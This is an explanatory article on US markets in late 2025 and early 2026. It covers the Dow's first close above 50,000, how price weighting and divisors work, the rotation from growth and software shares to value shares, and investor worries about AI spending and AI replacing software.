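# The stock market split of February 2026: the Dow above 50,000 and the rotation out of technology shares

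## What the Dow and the Nasdaq measure, and what rotation means

On Friday 6 February 2026, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, closed above 50,000 points for the first time. The Nasdaq Composite, which is weighted mostly toward technology companies, fell over the same week, and investors sold software shares heavily. Many analysts interpreted the split as a rotation, in which investors were losing enthusiasm for companies tied to artificial intelligence and bidding up shares in the rest of the market. Others saw it as panic, or as the first sign that an asset bubble was starting to deflate.

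Some of the split arises because the Dow and the Nasdaq Composite contain different companies and weight them differently, so a single day's trading can push one up and the other down. The 50,000 mark is also not very informative, because each 10,000-point climb is a smaller percentage gain than the last. The Dow doubled from 10,000 to 20,000 in almost 18 years, from March 1999 to January 2017, according to the dates in *130 Years of Stewardship* (Bakasa, 2026). Its climb from 40,000 to 50,000 took less than 21 months but was a gain of only 25%.

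### The Dow's formula

The journalist Charles Dow published the first figure on 26 May 1896. He added up the prices of 12 industrial shares, divided by 12 and got 40.94. The index has had 30 members since 1928, and the calculation is still a sum and a division:

Dow = (P₁ + P₂ + … + P₃₀) ÷ d

P₁ to P₃₀ are the prices of one share in each company, and d is the divisor, which keeps the index steady when something other than trading changes the sum of the prices. For example, a company may split each share into four at a quarter of the old price, spin off a division, or leave the index. Each time, S&P Dow Jones Indices, which runs the Dow, picks a new d that leaves the index where it was. It had to do this when Alphabet replaced Verizon on 29 June 2026, as its *Alphabet Set to Join and Honeywell International to Remain in Dow Jones* (2026) explained.

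Decades of splits have pushed the divisor far below 1. The 30 members' closing prices on 29 January 2026, listed in Dow Jones' *Averages Closing 65 Stocks*, add up to $7,970.48. The Dow closed that day at 49,071.56, according to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday, 1/29/2026* (2026), so the divisor was about 0.1624. A $1 rise in any member's price therefore added 1 ÷ 0.1624, or 6.16 points, the same figure that MarketWatch gave two weeks later in *Goldman Sachs, 3M Share Losses Lead Dow's 150-Point Drop* (2026). The effect is the same for Goldman Sachs at $940, where $1 is a tenth of a percent of the share price, as for Verizon at $40, where it is 2.5%.

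Under the Dow's formula, gains in three other stocks almost offset Microsoft's fall that same Thursday. Microsoft fell $48.13, about 10%, after its profit report, which took 296 points off the Dow. Caterpillar rose $21.96, IBM $15.08 and Honeywell $10.60, which together added 293 points. The Dow ended the day up 56 points, while the Nasdaq Composite lost 0.7%.

### Three ways to weight the same shares

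Take three invented companies. Alder is small but has an expensive share; Cedar is ten times as large and has a cheap one.

| Company | Share price | Number of shares | Market value | Weight by price | Weight by market value | Equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | $800 | 50 million | $40 billion | 80% | 8% | 33.3% |
| Birch | $150 | 400 million | $60 billion | 15% | 12% | 33.3% |
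| Cedar | $50 | 8 billion | $400 billion | 5% | 80% | 33.3% |

The prices add up to $1,000, so a price-weighted index like the Dow, with a divisor of 10, stands at 100. If Alder rises by 10%, to $880, that index gains 8%, to 108. An index weighted by market value gains only 0.8%, and an equally weighted one gains 3.3%. If Cedar rises by 10% instead, the price-weighted index gains 0.5% and the market-value index gains 8%. If Alder rises by 10% on a day when Cedar falls by 10%, the price-weighted index gains 7.5%, the market-value index loses 7.2%, and the equally weighted index does not move.

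A share split changes the companies' weights in the index even though it doesn't change what any company is worth. If Alder splits four for one, its price drops to $200 and the sum of the prices to $400, and a new divisor of 4 keeps the index at 100. But Alder's weight falls from 80% to 50%, and Cedar's rises from 5% to 12.5%.

Some professional investors distrust the Dow because it weights companies by share price, as The Wall Street Journal noted in *The Stocks That Punch Above Their Weight in the Dow* (2026) on the day of the record. The five members with the highest share prices, Goldman Sachs, Caterpillar, Microsoft, Home Depot and Amgen, made up about 35% of the index. If it were weighted by market value, the top five would be Nvidia, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Walmart, with a combined 69%. The committee that chooses the members monitors whether the highest share price is more than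 ten times the lowest, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices' *The Dow*. On 29 January, a Goldman Sachs share cost almost 24 times as much as a Verizon share.

None of this has mattered much over long periods. From the end of 1977 to November 2023, the Dow rose by 8.93% a year and the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies weighted by market value, rose by 8.90%. The gap between their returns can be wide over a week or a month, and the February split developed over weeks.

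The other indexes in this story use the weighting methods in the right-hand columns of the table. The S&P 500 weights companies by the market value of only the shares available for public trading, which excludes founders' large blocks, for example. The Nasdaq Composite includes nearly all common stocks listed only on the Nasdaq exchange and weights each by the company's full market value (Nasdaq, 2025). The Nasdaq-100 covers only about 100 of the largest non-financial companies on that exchange. The S&P 500 Equal Weight has the same members as the S&P 500 but gives each a weight of about 0.2%, and its managers restore those weights every quarter, as S&P Dow Jones Indices' *FAQ* on the index explains.

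### What the indexes contain

Price weighting also changes how much each industry counts in the index. The Dow's weights below are based on closing prices on 29 January. The S&P 500's weights are for 30 January and come from S&P Dow Jones Indices' *U.S. Sector Dashboard* (2026).

| Sector | Dow | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Financials | 27.9% | 12.9% |
| Information technology | 18.6% | 33.8% |
| Industrials | 16.1% | 8.6% |
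| Consumer discretionary | 12.4% | 10.4% |
| Health care | 12.2% | 9.4% |
| Materials | 4.4% | 2.0% |
| Consumer staples | 4.3% | 5.0% |
| Energy | 2.1% | 3.1% |
| Communication services | 1.9% | 10.7% |
| Utilities | none | 2.2% |
| Real estate | none | 1.9% |

The Dow had roughly twice the S&P 500's share of financials and industrials, and little more than half its share of technology. *Dow Jones Sets Record and Breaks Past 50,000* (South, 2026) lists Goldman Sachs alone at 11.97% of the Dow on the day of the record. The Nasdaq Composite, by contrast, was 63.5% technology on 30 June 2026, according to Nasdaq (2026), whose industry categories differ somewhat from S&P's.

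Suppose every technology share falls by 5% and every other share rises by 2%. With these weights, the Dow gains 0.7%, the S&P 500 loses 0.4% and the Nasdaq Composite loses 2.4%. A decent week for banks and machinery is enough to explain a record in the Dow during a bad week for technology.

The technology sector in the table excludes three of the companies that spend the most on AI, because S&P classifies Alphabet and Meta as communication services and Amazon as consumer discretionary.

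### Growth, value and breadth

Investors also sort shares by style. Growth shares are expensive relative to current profits because buyers expect much larger profits later; value shares are cheap relative to current profits or assets. S&P scores value by averaging three ratios: earnings, book value (roughly, assets minus debts) and sales, each divided by the share price. On 29 January Nvidia traded at 48 times its yearly earnings per share and the insurer Travelers at 10 times, roughly as one would expect of a growth share and a value share. But old-economy shares were not always cheap in early 2026. Caterpillar traded at 34 times earnings and Walmart at 41, both above Microsoft at 27.

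Cyclical shares, such as those of machinery makers, do well when the economy expands. Defensive shares, such as those of food producers and utilities, hold up when the economy weakens, because people keep buying necessities.

Breadth is the number of shares or sectors that take part in a rise. On the day Microsoft fell, 22 of the Dow's 30 shares rose, so breadth was good even though the index barely moved. A sector's average can mislead in the same way. Financials fell by more than any other S&P 500 sector in January, yet only 41 of the sector's 76 companies declined (S&P Global Market Intelligence, 2026). For the market as a whole, the usual check is to compare the S&P 500 Equal Weight with the ordinary S&P 500. If the equally weighted index does better, the typical company is outperforming the largest ones.

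These measures overlap. The Dow has historically leaned somewhat towards value, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Icons*, and the S&P 500 Equal Weight leans towards value and smaller companies. Both Nasdaq indexes lean towards growth industries, according to State Street (2026). So when value beats growth, the Dow tends to beat the Nasdaq Composite, and the equally weighted index tends to beat the ordinary one. An analyst who cites all three as separate signs of a rotation is counting much of the same evidence three times.

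### Rotation

Rotation is a shift in investors' demand from one group of shares to another, so that one group falls while the other rises. Textbook rotation follows the business cycle. In a guide to its sector indexes, S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026) describes investors moving into cyclicals when the economy expands and into defensives when it slows. In February 2026, analysts instead saw a rotation from AI-exposed companies to the rest of the market, and the common shorthand was that money was leaving technology.

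Every share that one investor sells, another buys, so money does not literally move out of one industry's shares and into another's. When a fund sells $1 billion of software shares, somebody else pays $1 billion for them. But the price can change. Cedar has 8 billion shares, priced at $50. If sellers can find buyers only at $45, and 10 million shares change hands at that price, buyers pay sellers $450 million and Cedar's market value falls by $40 billion. That $40 billion does not go into bank shares or anywhere else. (Companies can change the sum invested in them by issuing new shares or buying back old ones, but trading between investors does not.) Reports of withdrawals from technology funds may be accurate, but they describe only one group of holders, and other investors bought the shares that those funds sold.

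In a rotation, one group of shares falls while the others hold up or rise. In a general crisis, most groups fall together, and the credit spread, the extra interest that companies pay over government bonds, widens as lenders start to fear defaults.

That test has a weakness, since two groups can move apart for unrelated reasons. Banks may rise on good news about lending in the same week that software falls on bad news about software, even if nobody sold one to buy the other. Correlations do not settle whether investors are rotating. S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026) found that technology's daily excess returns moved against those of all ten other sectors in 2025 and continued to in January. Some of this apparent rotation is built into the measure, because an excess return is a sector's return minus the market's. Technology is a third of the market, so whenever it lags, the other sectors taken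 together must beat the market.

### The letter K

Commentators also compared the split to the letter K. The comparison dates from 2020, when economists argued over which letter the recovery from the pandemic slump would resemble on a chart: a V for a quick rebound, a U for a slow one, or a W for a relapse. In a K-shaped recovery, professionals who could work from home and people who owned shares would be on the rising arm, and workers in restaurants, travel and shops would be on the falling one.

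By 2025 the phrase had widened to a "K-shaped economy", in which richer households and strong industries pull away from poorer households and small businesses. In *AI Boom Underpinning a K-Shaped Economy?*, Franzese (2026) quotes the economist Otaviano Canuto, who calls the AI boom the "upward-pointing part of the K" because it enriched people who already owned shares while real wages came under pressure. Eric Winograd, an economist at the investment firm AllianceBernstein, said that the divide is years or decades old and that only its close tie to share prices and AI spending is new.

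Commentators then applied the term to the stock market itself, where a K-shaped market is one in which one group of shares rises while another falls. The bank Rothschild & Co grouped shares into K-shaped baskets. The positions in the market partly reversed those in the economy, as many AI-exposed shares were on the lower arm in February 2026 and makers of physical goods were on the upper. A reader who sees "K-shaped" in an article from that month has to check whether it refers to the economy or the market. The two are also connected, because a long fall in the shares on the lower arm would reduce the wealth that supports the upper arm of the economy.

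### Three kinds of AI-exposed company

"AI-exposed" covers three groups of companies with different stakes in AI. AI spenders, also known as hyperscalers, build and pay for data centres. They are chiefly Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, and their shareholders worry that capital spending will exceed the revenue it brings in. Franzese quotes Michael Field of the research firm Morningstar, who said investors were comfortable with this spending when it was "a side bet" but much less so once the whole business was at risk. AI suppliers sell what the data centres need, such as Nvidia's chips or Caterpillar's generators. AI-threatened companies sell products that investors fear AI will replace. Software makers such as Salesforce are the main example, but insurers' shares also fell on this fear in February, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence's *S&P 500 dips 0.9% in February* (2026).

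The same news can affect these companies in opposite ways. If Amazon raises its budget for data centres, its own shares may fall while its suppliers' shares rise. An impressive new AI model hurts software makers but strengthens the case for spending on data centres. Evidence that customers will not pay for AI would hurt the spenders and their suppliers but should help software makers. So when all of them fall on the same day, "fear of AI" is too vague an explanation. Either investors have several different worries or they are selling for some broader reason. Microsoft belongs to two of these groups, because it spends on data centres and also sells office software that AI might displace.

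The Dow included companies from many industries, weighted by share price rather than market value. At the prices of 29 January, Microsoft and Amazon together made up 8.5% of the index and Salesforce 2.7%. Meta was not in it, and Alphabet would not join until June. Caterpillar, at $665 a share, made up 8.3%, while Nvidia, the most valuable company in the index, made up 2.4%.

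## October 2025 to January 2026: value shares begin to beat growth shares

The split began about three months before the Dow passed 50,000. Until then, growth shares had been ahead. From January 2023 to the end of October 2025, they returned 112% in developed countries, while value shares returned 47% (Investcentre, 2026). In the US, technology produced a good part of that lead. Barnes and Raghavan (2026), in *Russell US Indexes Spotlight*, calculated that large US shares returned 85% in the three years to December 2025, but would have returned 51% if every industry had been weighted equally.

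### What fund managers believed in November

Bank of America surveys professional investors every month. Between 7 and 13 November 2025 it polled 172 managers who ran $475 billion, according to *Fund managers remain bullish despite bubble fears and overvalued markets* (Jones, 2025). *For the first time in 20 years, AI bubble fears have fund* (Lichtenberg, 2025) gives 202 managers and $550 billion, probably because it includes participants who answered only the bank's regional questions.

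Forty-five percent of the managers saw an AI bubble as the biggest risk to markets, up from 33% in October. For the first time since August 2005, managers who thought companies were overinvesting outnumbered those who thought the opposite, by 20 percentage points. The bank attributed this to the size of AI capital spending and the way companies were financing it.

But these managers were still buying shares. They held only 3.7% of their funds in cash, and the bank's measure of their optimism was at its highest since February. Just over half said AI was already raising productivity. Just over half also said AI shares were in a bubble, down one percentage point since October. The Magnificent Seven (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla) were the most crowded trade, according to 54% of the managers. Over the previous month, they had shifted money towards health care, consumer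 staples, banks and bonds.

The bank treats cash of 4% or less as a signal to sell. Cash had been as low as 3.7% on 20 earlier occasions since 2002, and shares fell within one to three months every time. This time shares dipped in November but recovered, so the signal was wrong over three months. The FTSE All-World index gained 4.2% in dollars between the end of October and the end of January, according to FTSE Russell's *Performance Insights* (2026).

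### The turn in the indexes

The Russell indexes are the usual measures of US share performance. The Russell 1000 covers roughly the 1,000 largest companies, and its Value and Growth versions sort them by style. The Russell 2000 covers the next 2,000 or so by size. The returns below include dividends.

| Index | October | November and December | January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell 1000 Value | under +1% | about +3% | +4.6% |
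| Russell 1000 Growth | about +3.5% | about −2.5% | −1.5% |
| Russell 1000 | +2.2% | +0.2% | +1.4% |
| Russell 2000 | +1.8% | +0.4% | +5.4% |
| World outside the US, in dollars | +1.9% | +3.1% | +6.0% |

The January figures for value and growth come from Baker Boyer's *Market Update*. The earlier value and growth figures are estimates based on Barnes and Raghavan's fourth-quarter returns and the three-month price changes in D.A. Davidson's *Markets Gain in January, But Not All Rallies Are the Same* (2026). The figures in the other rows are either taken directly from FTSE Russell's monthly reports, including *Monthly Performance Report US January 2026* (2026), or calculated from them by division.

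Growth shares still beat value shares comfortably in October. Value shares took the lead in November, when investors began to doubt that AI data centres would earn back their cost. FTSE Russell's *Performance Insights* (2025) also cites heavier borrowing, AI companies investing in and lending to one another, and uncertainty about whether the Federal Reserve would cut interest rates in December. US technology shares lost 2.3% in November.

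A fair part of value's lead had little to do with AI. Health care shares gained 9.2%, which helped value because health care is one of the largest sectors in the Russell 1000 Value. They rose because drug makers had reached deals over the prices of weight-loss drugs and investors hoped that Congress would extend health insurance subsidies. In January, energy shares rose by about 14% as Middle East tensions and severe cold in the US pushed up the oil price.

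The number of rising shares followed much the same pattern, with an interruption in December. Silverblatt (2025), in *U.S. Equities December 2025*, counted 204 shares in the S&P 500 that rose in October and 298 that fell, even though the index gained 2.3%. In November the index barely moved, but 324 shares rose. In December more shares fell than rose again, and without the Magnificent Seven the index's return, including dividends, would have been negative.

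S&P Dow Jones Indices reported that the S&P 500 Equal Weight beat the ordinary S&P 500 by 3% over the three months to 28 January. It did so mainly because it holds less technology, so its lead largely reflects the same shift as value's lead over growth.

Small companies did not pull well ahead of large ones until January. In the fourth quarter the Russell 2000 did slightly worse than the Russell 1000, and within the Russell 1000 the 200 largest companies returned 3.0% while the other 800 or so returned 0.2%. Investors at first favoured cheap large companies over expensive large ones.

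Foreign shares had been beating US shares for much longer than value had been beating growth. Developed markets outside the US beat the S&P 500 by almost 15 percentage points in 2025, the widest margin since 1993, though foreign and US shares were level in November, when value began to lead. Technology hardware contributed more than any other industry to the foreign lead in January, and South Korean shares gained 27.5% in dollars, so the lead was not a move away from AI. A weaker dollar also helped, since the gain outside the US was 4.7% in local currencies. An American who sold technology shares in January and bought a foreign index fund would still have had considerable exposure to AI.

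Several commentators attributed the turn to profits. ClearBridge's *AOR Update* (2026) argued that the largest companies' lead in profit growth began to narrow late in 2025, which helped to start the rotation. Forecasts only partly support this. *Wall Street's rotation into value has a warning like dot-com bust* (Leon, 2026) reported that analysts expected 2026 profits to rise by 27.1% for companies in the growth index and 6.4% for those in the value index, so the lead was still very wide, though it may have been shrinking. Tommy Garvey of the fund manager GMO made a better argument, based on price. He told Leon that growth shares were so expensive that even very good results would disappoint, while value shares needed only moderate results to rise.

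### How far growth fell behind

Leon, writing for Bloomberg, reported that the Russell 1000 Value index gained 8.6% from the start of November to 3 February, 14 percentage points better than the Growth index. The Growth index therefore lost about 5%. Axios (2026) wrote on 5 February that growth shares had lagged value shares by 37% since early November, but that figure is far too large. To trail by 37 points, the Growth index would have had to lose about 28%, and the S&P 500, which has much of its value in the same companies, could not then have been setting records in late January.

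Other measures are consistent with Bloomberg's. In D.A. Davidson's figures to the end of January, value shares rose 7.5% in price and growth shares fell 4.0%, a gap of 11.5 points. Investcentre's figures for developed countries show a gap of 14 points, even with most of February included. Axios did not name the index behind its number.

The size of the gap depends on the index, though. In January, the gap between Russell's value and growth indexes was about six points. Gabriel (2026) reported in *Dividends bolt out of the gate, while growth is the glue* that a fund tracking S&P's value index rose 2.4% that month and its growth counterpart rose 0.5%, a gap of about two points. S&P and Russell cover mostly the same companies but sort them by different rules.

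Value shares beat growth shares by fourteen points in three months. They had last done so by that much over a similar period in 2022, when the whole market was falling, and before that in 2001, early in the dot-com bust. But Andrew Greenebaum of the investment bank Jefferies noted that over a full year the two styles were "merely back to neutral".

### Software and chip shares part

In November investors sold both software and hardware shares. Hardware makers, including chip companies, reduced the Russell 1000's return by 0.62 percentage points, and software companies reduced it by 0.30 points. The selling fits the fund managers' fear of overinvestment.

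The pattern changed in January, when hardware added 0.67 points to the index's return and software subtracted 0.75. US technology as a whole lost only 0.2% because hardware's gains largely offset software's losses. Fear of overinvestment cannot explain this split, because it should have hurt chip makers too. Investors had also begun to worry that AI would replace software.

According to *Software vs. Semiconductors* (Shipp, 2026), a company has less reason to rent a software tool if AI lets its own developers build one quickly. New products such as Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an application that can read and edit a user's files, might let staff without technical training build tools too. By 27 January, large US chip companies traded at 43.6 times their expected earnings and large software companies at 32.4 times.

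Shipp found that odd. Chip makers go through booms in which they add too much capacity and prices fall, whereas software firms collect predictable subscriptions and can sell another copy for almost nothing. Investors have traditionally paid more for businesses like software. Shipp also doubted that large firms would soon cancel their software contracts in bulk, citing JPMorgan's statement that it was not abandoning its business software. Shipp saw more danger for nonessential products, and for software suppliers in general if AI slows the hiring of office workers and so limits the number of users. Shipp thought software shares could recover against chip shares before the end of March.

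The selling worsened on 29 January, when the iShares Expanded Tech-Software Sector ETF (IGV), which holds a broad set of software shares, fell 5.4%. That took its loss for the month to more than 13% and left it about 22% below its recent high, according to CNBC's *Software Stocks Enter Bear Market On AI Disruption Fear With ServiceNow Plunging*. With one trading day left in January, the fund was heading for its worst month since October 2008.

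Shares in ServiceNow, which sells software for managing office workflows, fell by 10% even though the company beat forecasts for the quarter and raised its guidance above what analysts expected. Analysts at Morgan Stanley called the results "Good, but not good enough". Shares in the German company SAP fell by 15% after the disappointing news that its backlog of cloud contracts had grown by 16%, when analysts had expected about 26%.

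### Microsoft and Meta

Microsoft reported on the evening of 28 January. The next day its shares closed 10% lower at $433.50, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft’s historic plunge* (2026). The company lost $357 billion in market value, the second-largest one-day loss in stock market history after Nvidia's $593 billion a year earlier, as Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft’s $357 Billion Rout Is Worst Since Deepseek Hit Nvidia* (2026) noted. (Some reports gave $440 billion, which was the loss at noon.)

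Sales of Azure and Microsoft's other cloud services grew by 39%, slightly less than the 39.4% analysts had expected, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft suffers sharpest one-day stock fall since 2020* (2026). The miss made headlines, but the $357 billion fall in Microsoft's market value is hard to explain by such a small shortfall.

Two other numbers probably mattered more. *Microsoft’s $440 billion wipeout, and investors angry about OpenAI’s debt, explained* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Microsoft's capital spending had risen by 66% to $37.5 billion in the quarter. Microsoft also disclosed that about 45% of its $625 billion in contracted future sales, or roughly $280 billion, came from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. OpenAI's revenue had barely passed $20 billion in 2025, and it had promised its suppliers about $1.4 trillion. Oracle, which was borrowing heavily to build data centres for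 OpenAI, had already lost half its market value since September.

Investors reacted the opposite way to Meta, which was also raising its spending. Its shares rose enough to offset most of Microsoft's effect on the S&P 500, according to WTOP. Revenue rose 24% from a year earlier thanks to online advertising, and the company's forecast was higher than analysts had expected. Axios and Roytburg reached much the same conclusion, that investors would accept heavy spending on AI from a company that could show what it earned in return.

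That is plausible, but two companies are weak evidence for it. Microsoft sells software as well as spending heavily on AI, so an investor who worried only about AI replacing software would also have sold Microsoft and kept Meta. Microsoft fell on the same day as ServiceNow and SAP, neither of which is among the big AI spenders. Its share price alone doesn't show whether investors were worried about AI spending or about AI replacing software.

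### The end of January

None of this hurt the main indexes much. On 27 January the S&P 500 closed at a record 6,978.60, according to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Tuesday, 1/27/2026* (2026). Gains for Apple and for Microsoft, which plunged two days later, helped lift the index even though more of its shares fell than rose. The Dow lost 0.8%, partly because of a sharp drop in the health insurer UnitedHealth.

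The next morning the S&P 500 passed 7,000 for the first time but fell back below that level within minutes, according to Axios' *S&P 500 tops 7,000 for the first time ever* (2026). Wang (2026), in *S&P 500 hits 7,000 for the first time*, attributed the final gains more to energy and materials companies than to technology companies.

Lenders also seemed calm. In January, US high-yield bonds, which weaker companies issue, returned 0.5%, while bonds issued by safer companies returned 0.2%. In a general crisis, the riskier bonds usually do worse. The VIX, an index of how much investors expect the S&P 500 to swing, jumped from under 15 to over 20 by 20 January, but the jump came during a dispute between the US and Europe over Greenland.

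Even after Microsoft's plunge, the S&P 500 closed at 6,969 on 29 January and the Dow stayed above 49,000. The Dow fell slightly on the last trading day and ended the month at about 48,900, a little over 2% short of 50,000. It gained 1.7% in January, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence's *S&P 500 rises 1.4% in January; small-cap stocks outperform* (2026).

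## 2 to 6 February: software shares fall and the Dow closes above 50,000

The Dow ended January at 48,892 points and had to rise 2.3% to reach 50,000. It did so within a week, but almost all of the rise came on Friday 6 February. At Thursday's close, the Dow was only 16 points above its end-of-January level.

| Day | Dow | S&P 500 | Nasdaq Composite | Russell 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 2 February | 49,407.66 (+1.1%) | 6,976.44 (+0.5%) | 23,592.11 (+0.6%) | +1.0% |
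| Tuesday 3 February | 49,240.99 (−0.3%) | 6,917.81 (−0.8%) | 23,255.19 (−1.4%) | +0.3% |
| Wednesday 4 February | 49,501.30 (+0.5%) | 6,882.72 (−0.5%) | 22,904.58 (−1.5%) | −0.9% |
| Thursday 5 February | 48,908.72 (−1.2%) | 6,798.40 (−1.2%) | 22,540.58 (−1.6%) | about −1.8% |
| Friday 6 February | 50,115.67 (+2.5%) | 6,932.30 (+2.0%) | 23,031.21 (+2.2%) | +3.6% |
| Whole week | +2.5% | −0.1% | −1.8% | +2.2% |

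Thursday's closes are Friday's closes minus Friday's gains, and the Russell 2000's loss on Thursday is an estimate from its change over the week.

The Dow beat the Nasdaq Composite by 4.3 percentage points over the week. About three of those points came on Tuesday and Wednesday, and only 0.3 came on Friday. Most of the split therefore came before the Dow's record close on Friday, so the two need separate explanations.

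### Monday to Thursday

On Monday, 2 February, Asian shares tumbled before US trading began, silver was down 9% at one point, and gold briefly fell below $4,500 an ounce. US shares still rose, according to Associated Press' *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 2/2/2026* (2026), and a report on American manufacturing was better than economists had expected. The S&P 500 closed about two points below its record of 27 January.

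The heavy selling of technology shares began on Tuesday. Nvidia and Microsoft pulled the indexes down, as did software makers and other companies that investors thought would lose business to AI-powered competitors. Yet most shares in the S&P 500 rose (Associated Press, *How major US stock indexes fared Tuesday, 2/3/2026*, 2026), and so did the Russell 2000. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, also rose after reporting a better profit than analysts expected.

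On Wednesday 4 February, investors sold chip makers too. Late in the morning, Nvidia was down 3.2% and its rival Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) was down 15.8%, even though AMD had beaten profit forecasts and given an outlook above expectations. Eight of the S&P 500's 11 sectors were up then, and the S&P 500 Equal Weight was up 0.8% while the ordinary index was down 0.2%, according to *Market continues to rotate out of tech* (2026), a Briefing.com market update. WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday, 2/4/2026* (2026) reported that most S&P 500 shares closed higher.

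Company results explain part of what looks like a typical rotation. The drug maker Eli Lilly rose 9.7% after strong results, which lifted the whole health care sector. About 100 members of the S&P 500 reported that week, according to Briefing.com's *Weekly Wrap* (2026). If one fund manager bought Eli Lilly on its results and another sold AMD on its outlook, their trades would together produce the same pattern as one manager moving money from chip shares to drug shares.

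The Dow's moves during Wednesday's session also fit the rotation story less well than its close suggests. The index was up more than 408 points at its high, down 92 in the early afternoon and up 260 at the close. When it was down 92, Goldman Sachs had fallen 4.5% and Caterpillar 3.8%, while the drug maker Amgen had risen 8.2%, according to *Dow Slips ~90 Points as GS, NVDA, CAT Weigh; Amgen Surges* (2026). Each dollar change in a share price moved the Dow by 6.16 points, so Goldman Sachs took 263 points off the index and Caterpillar 165, while Amgen added 171.

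Goldman Sachs lost roughly $46 a share and Caterpillar almost $25 between Tuesday's close and Thursday's, even though commentators often named them as the companies investors were moving into. Those losses took about 440 points off the Dow. The index fell by only 332 points over those two days, so its other 28 members together must have added about 100 points.

Thursday's decline looked more general. The Dow and the S&P 500 both lost 1.2%, and shares of smaller companies fell further. By early afternoon the Dow was down 501 points, and *Dow Slides 500 Points Below 49K as CRM, AMZN, NKE Weigh* (2026) singled out Salesforce, Amazon and Nike. Those three stocks accounted for about 132 points, so most of the fall came from other companies in the index. Late that day Bitcoin fell to near $60,000, less than half of its October record.

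Fear of AI doesn't explain the fall in Bitcoin or the swings in silver. Some investors were probably just cutting their riskier holdings that week, including technology shares. But investors didn't rush into government bonds. The yield on 10-year Treasuries, which falls when investors buy them, ended the week only 0.03 percentage points lower.

### Anthropic's tools and the spending plans

Choe (2026), in *Dow soars by 1,200 points to top 50,000 for the first time*, gave two AI-related reasons for the week's losses. AI might take customers from software companies, and the largest technology companies might never earn back what they were spending on it.

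Software shares fell especially hard after Anthropic released free tools that automate work such as legal services. A company's lawyers, for example, may pay a yearly subscription per user for a program that searches and checks contracts. If a general AI model can do the same work with a free add-on, the program's maker has to cut its price, offer something better or lose the customer. The same applies to other office software.

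Anthropic's tools were a trigger for the selling, but investors were already worried about software companies. ServiceNow and SAP shares had plunged on 29 January, when the software fund IGV was about 22% below its recent high. The tools were too new to have cost any software company much revenue. Investors were changing their estimates of sales several years away, which is one reason the shares could move so far in a few days.

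Alphabet and Amazon set off the worry about spending. Late on Wednesday, Alphabet forecast capital spending of up to $185 billion for 2026, and late on Thursday, Amazon forecast about $200 billion. For comparison, Microsoft had spent $37.5 billion in its latest quarter, a rate of $150 billion a year. Amazon's planned spending was not all for AI, since its chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned robotics and satellites.

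Amazon's shares fell 4.4% on Thursday, before it published its plan, and another 5.6% on Friday, after publication, and lost almost 10% over the two days. Profit slightly below forecasts also hurt the shares. On Friday, Alphabet fell 2.5% and Meta fell 1.3%, eight days after investors had welcomed Meta's results and accepted its higher spending.

Software shares dragged the market down on Tuesday, before either spending plan was public, so that day's fall points more to the fear that AI would replace software. Amazon's drop on Friday points more to the fear of overspending, because software and chip shares rose that day. Neither fear explains AMD's plunge on Wednesday well, because AI tools that replace office software need more chips, and AMD's results gave no sign that its customers were cutting back. AMD's shares may simply have been too expensive for good results to satisfy buyers, as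 Garvey of GMO had argued about growth shares in general.

An investor can reasonably hold both fears, even though they seem to contradict each other. Customers should be willing to pay for AI that can replace a legal department's software, and their payments could cover the cost of the data centres. But Anthropic's tools were free. A free tool can take a software company's customers without bringing in the revenue to justify $200 billion of spending, unless it also leads people to buy something else. Anyone who expected AI to be useful and cheap therefore had reason to sell shares in both software makers and Amazon.

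### The record day was a good day for technology

On Friday the Dow rose by 1,206.95 points to 50,115.67. Technology gained 4.1%, the most of any sector in the S&P 500, according to *DJIA hits record highs as tech attempts to regain footing* (2026), Briefing.com's report on the close. The chip makers Nvidia and Broadcom rose 7.8% and 7.1%, and the software fund gained 3.5%. The S&P 500 rose 2.0%, its best day since May. Technology makes up about a third of the index, so it produced roughly two thirds of that rise.

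So investors were not fleeing technology when the Dow passed 50,000. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite gained 2.2%, nearly as much as the Dow.

Amazon's spending plan helped cause the rally. Chip shares rose because investors expected Amazon and Alphabet to buy more data-centre equipment, as Fox Business' *Dow closes above 50,000 for first time* also reported. Briefing.com thought part of the rebound was technical, meaning that some investors bought simply because prices had fallen so far.

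Nine of the 11 sectors rose. Technology gained the most, followed by industrials at 2.8%. Communication services, which includes Alphabet and Meta, and consumer discretionary, which includes Amazon, fell. United Airlines gained 9.3% and Delta about 8% after the University of Michigan's preliminary index of consumer sentiment came in at 57.3, above the forecast of about 54. Bitcoin climbed back above $70,000, which lifted the trading firms Robinhood by 14% and Coinbase by 13%.

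The sentiment figure was weaker evidence of a strong economy than the airline shares suggested. The survey's interviews ended on Monday, before most of the week's losses in technology shares. Sentiment improved most among households that owned shares, while among those without any it stayed at what the survey's director, Joanne Hsu, called "dismal levels". Part of Friday's good news about consumers was therefore a result of earlier gains in the stock market, another example of the K-shaped economy.

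Chip shares had mostly recovered by Friday's close. The PHLX Semiconductor Index, which tracks them, finished the week slightly higher, and Broadcom had made up its losses, though Nvidia was still down by about 3% for the week. Microsoft closed at $401.14, 7.5% below its price after the plunge of 29 January, and Amazon had its lowest close of the week. The losses that remained were therefore mainly among companies that AI might replace and companies that were paying for it, while AI suppliers had largely avoided them.

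President Donald Trump celebrated the record on social media, writing that it had come "three years ahead of schedule" and telling readers to remember it at the midterm elections.

### How 30 share prices added up to 50,000

The Dow's divisor can be used to calculate how many points each company added. The divisor was still about 0.162, so a $1 change in any member's share price moved the index by 6.16 points, according to MarketWatch's *Dow Rallies Nearly 725 Points On Gains For NVIDIA Corp., JPMorgan Chase* (2026). The day's gain of 1,206.95 points reflected a $196 rise in the sum of the 30 share prices.

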